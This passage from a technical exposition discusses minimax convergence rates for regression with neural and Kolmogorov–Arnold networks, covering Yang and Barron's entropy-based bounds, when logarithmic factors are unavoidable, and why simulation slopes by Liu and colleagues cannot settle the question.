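The lower bound uses Fano's inequality without any bumps. The bump argument compares the data with pure noise, which works only if all the targets on the list are close to zero. Yang and Barron compare the data with a mixture. They cover the class with balls of radius $\varepsilon_n$, pick a centre at random and generate all n observations from it. Every target has a centre within $\varepsilon_n$, and the mixture gives that centre a weight of one over the number of balls. If we measure distance by the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the divergence between the data and the mixture is at most

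$$\log N(\varepsilon_n) + n\varepsilon_n^2 = 2n\varepsilon_n^2,$$

even for targets that are far apart. The mutual information has the same bound, so the list can come from the whole class.

The mixture also gives an estimator, which predicts each observation from the earlier ones by Bayes' rule and averages the n predictive distributions. The divergences of the successive predictions add up to the total above, so the average diverges from the truth by at most $2\varepsilon_n^2$. A last step turns this average into a regression function. Because the estimator averages over an enormous finite cover, it shows that the rate is achievable, but not that least squares over networks achieves it.

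A Hölder ball is rich, because halving ε multiplies its entropy by about $2^{d/\alpha}$. The earlier calculation of Stone's rate therefore holds for every α and d, with no logarithm. Steep targets alone do not add one. Functions on the unit interval with bounded total variation can jump, but their entropy is still of order 1/ε and their rate is $n^{-2/3}$. A bump of height h uses up 2h of the total variation, so each function can have only a few tall bumps.

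For other targets the logarithm is unavoidable. One of Yang and Barron's examples consists of periodic functions of several variables with bounded mixed differences, which measure how the function changes when several variables move at once. If v variables share the lowest smoothness r > 1, the entropy is of order

$$\varepsilon^{-1/r}\,\big(\log(1/\varepsilon)\big)^{(1+1/(2r))(v-1)}.$$

Solving $M(\varepsilon_n) = n\varepsilon_n^2$ gives a minimax rate of

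$$n^{-2r/(2r+1)}\,(\log n)^{v-1}.$$

With one such variable there is no logarithm, and with five there are four.

The theorem does not cover classes with a fixed number of parameters. If M(ε) = p log(1/ε), the ratio M(ε/2)/M(ε) tends to 1, so the class is not rich. Yang and Barron's upper bound then has a factor of log n, while their lower bound is smaller than order 1/n. Global entropy is not enough to determine the minimax rate here. A linear space of dimension p and a sum of p bumps have global entropies of the same form but different local entropies, and their minimax rates are p/n and p log(n/p)/n respectively.

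Even with a matching lower bound of this kind, the upper bound for a particular estimator can still contain logarithmic factors. *Minimax rates for learning spectral Barron functions by deep ReLU neural networks* applies Yang and Barron's method to functions defined by the decay of their Fourier transforms, and finds that least squares over deep networks is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

### Fitting inside the smoothness class

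For α > d/2, least squares attains the log-free rate if it minimises only over networks in a fixed Hölder ball, somewhat larger than the ball of targets. The entropy exponent of these networks is at most d/α, which is below 2, so the localised integral gives the minimax rate for any number of parameters. The constrained networks must still approximate the target. The slope bound above is the case α = d = 1, where piecewise linear interpolation of the target never increases the slope.

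The method requires α > d/2, which limits it in two ways. First, ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so unless they are linear, they do not lie in a Hölder ball with α > 1. A direct constraint therefore works for them only when there is one input variable (d = 1). Second, when α ≤ d/2, the integral needs a cutoff, and counting parameters gives a better result, even with its logarithm.

Spline components are smoother, which helps with the Kolmogorov–Arnold networks of Liu and colleagues. Their upper bound on the minimax error has a logarithm that their lower bound lacks. The targets combine a fixed number of one-variable functions of smoothness α, and the outer functions have bounded slopes, so covering each component gives a cover of the whole class. The entropy is therefore of order $\varepsilon^{-1/\alpha}$, and Yang and Barron's theorem shows that the minimax rate is exactly $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+1)}$,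 without the logarithm.

Constrained least squares can reach this rate too. Liu and colleagues bound the values of the fitted components and the slopes of the outer functions, but not their higher derivatives. If we also bound the derivatives of order α, as the definition of the targets does, the fitted class has entropy $\varepsilon^{-1/\alpha}$ as well. Since α is a whole number, $1/\alpha$ is at most 1 and the entropy integral converges. Splines of order greater than α can satisfy the extra constraint without losing accuracy. The local entropy condition in Proposition 1 of the paper is still of interest for the original estimator, which lacks this constraint.

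### What simulations can show

A factor of $(\log n)^j$ is hard to see in data. On a graph of log error against log n, the rate $n^{-a}(\log n)^j$ has slope

$$-a + \frac{j}{\log n}.$$

The shift is $0.11j$ at $n = 10^4$ and $0.05j$ at $n = 10^8$. The logarithmic factor grows with $n$, but its effect on the slope shrinks.

Liu and colleagues tested their rate on targets of known smoothness, built from sine waves whose coefficients decrease at a chosen speed. For α = 2, they used a target with one input, a two-input target that multiplies its components, and a five-input target that adds its components. The targets had standard deviation 1, the noise was normal with standard deviation 0.05, and n ran from 400 to 25,600. They fitted cubic splines, with a number of breakpoints proportional to $(n/\log n)^{1/5}$, and measured the error against the noise-free target at 20,000 new points. They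 ran each setting ten times. Over this range of n, the predicted slope of log error against log n is −0.80 without the logarithmic factor and about −0.70 with it.

| Target | Inputs | Fitted slope | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 5 | −0.86 | −0.92 to −0.83 |
| Single variable | 1 | −0.87 | −0.94 to −0.76 |
| Multiplicative | 2 | −0.85 | −0.89 to −0.53 |

All three slopes are steeper than both predictions. This is compatible with the theorem, which gives only an upper bound, but we cannot tell from the slopes which prediction is right. Both predictions lie inside the interval for the multiplicative target and outside the interval for the additive target.

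One reason is that the error is a sum of two terms with different slopes. Liu and colleagues estimated the approximation error of the additive target by refitting the same networks to 40,000 noiseless observations, and its slope was −0.64. The number of coefficients p for this target rises only from 66 to 108 over the range of n, partly because every spline has a few coefficients even with few breakpoints, so p/n has a slope of −0.88 and p log n/n has a slope of −0.76. The fitted slope depends on the relative size of the two terms, which changes with n. The same effect appears when the smoothness α varies. For α = 1, 2 and 3, the fitted slopes are −0.81, −0.86 and −1.01, while the exponents without the logarithm are −0.67, −0.80 and −0.86.

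Liu and colleagues also compared the size of the error with the sum of the measured approximation error and $\sigma^2p/(n-p)$, a standard formula for linear regression, without fitting any constants. This sum reproduced the slopes to within 0.10 for several dimensions and noise levels. They point out that it contains no logarithm, and that a factor of log n would make the noise term six to ten times larger. This is the best evidence in the paper against a logarithm for these targets. But the predicted and measured slopes still differ by as much as the logarithm would shift them. The theorem also does not specify its constant, so a smaller constant could offset much of the factor, and log n grows only by a factor of 1.7 over the range of n.

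The choice of targets matters more, because a minimax rate concerns the worst target in a class and these simulations use a few fixed ones. Near a typical target, a small change in the coefficients changes the function almost linearly, so least squares should behave much like linear regression with p coefficients. The bump argument gets its logarithm near the zero function, where a bump of height zero could be anywhere. Liu and colleagues came closer to this situation in one fit, where they gave the additive target an unnecessary multiplicative unit, whose inner functions have no effect when its outer function is zero. The median error was 5.6 times as large as without the unit, more than doubling the number of coefficients would explain. But the slope was −1.08, which is steeper rather than flatter, and its interval was among the widest.

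They fitted the slopes to median errors because, they say, the optimisation sometimes stalls for the multiplicative target. The theorem, however, bounds the mean error, which is more sensitive than the median to occasional bad fits.

Their comparison with ordinary ReLU networks is also inconclusive. Six logarithmic factors would flatten a slope of −0.80 to about −0.04 over this range, whereas the networks had slopes between −0.68 and −0.95. But these networks had three layers of width 128 at every sample size, and the optimiser ran for a fixed number of steps. The theorems apply to near-exact minimisers over networks that grow with n, so they don't predict a slope for this experiment.
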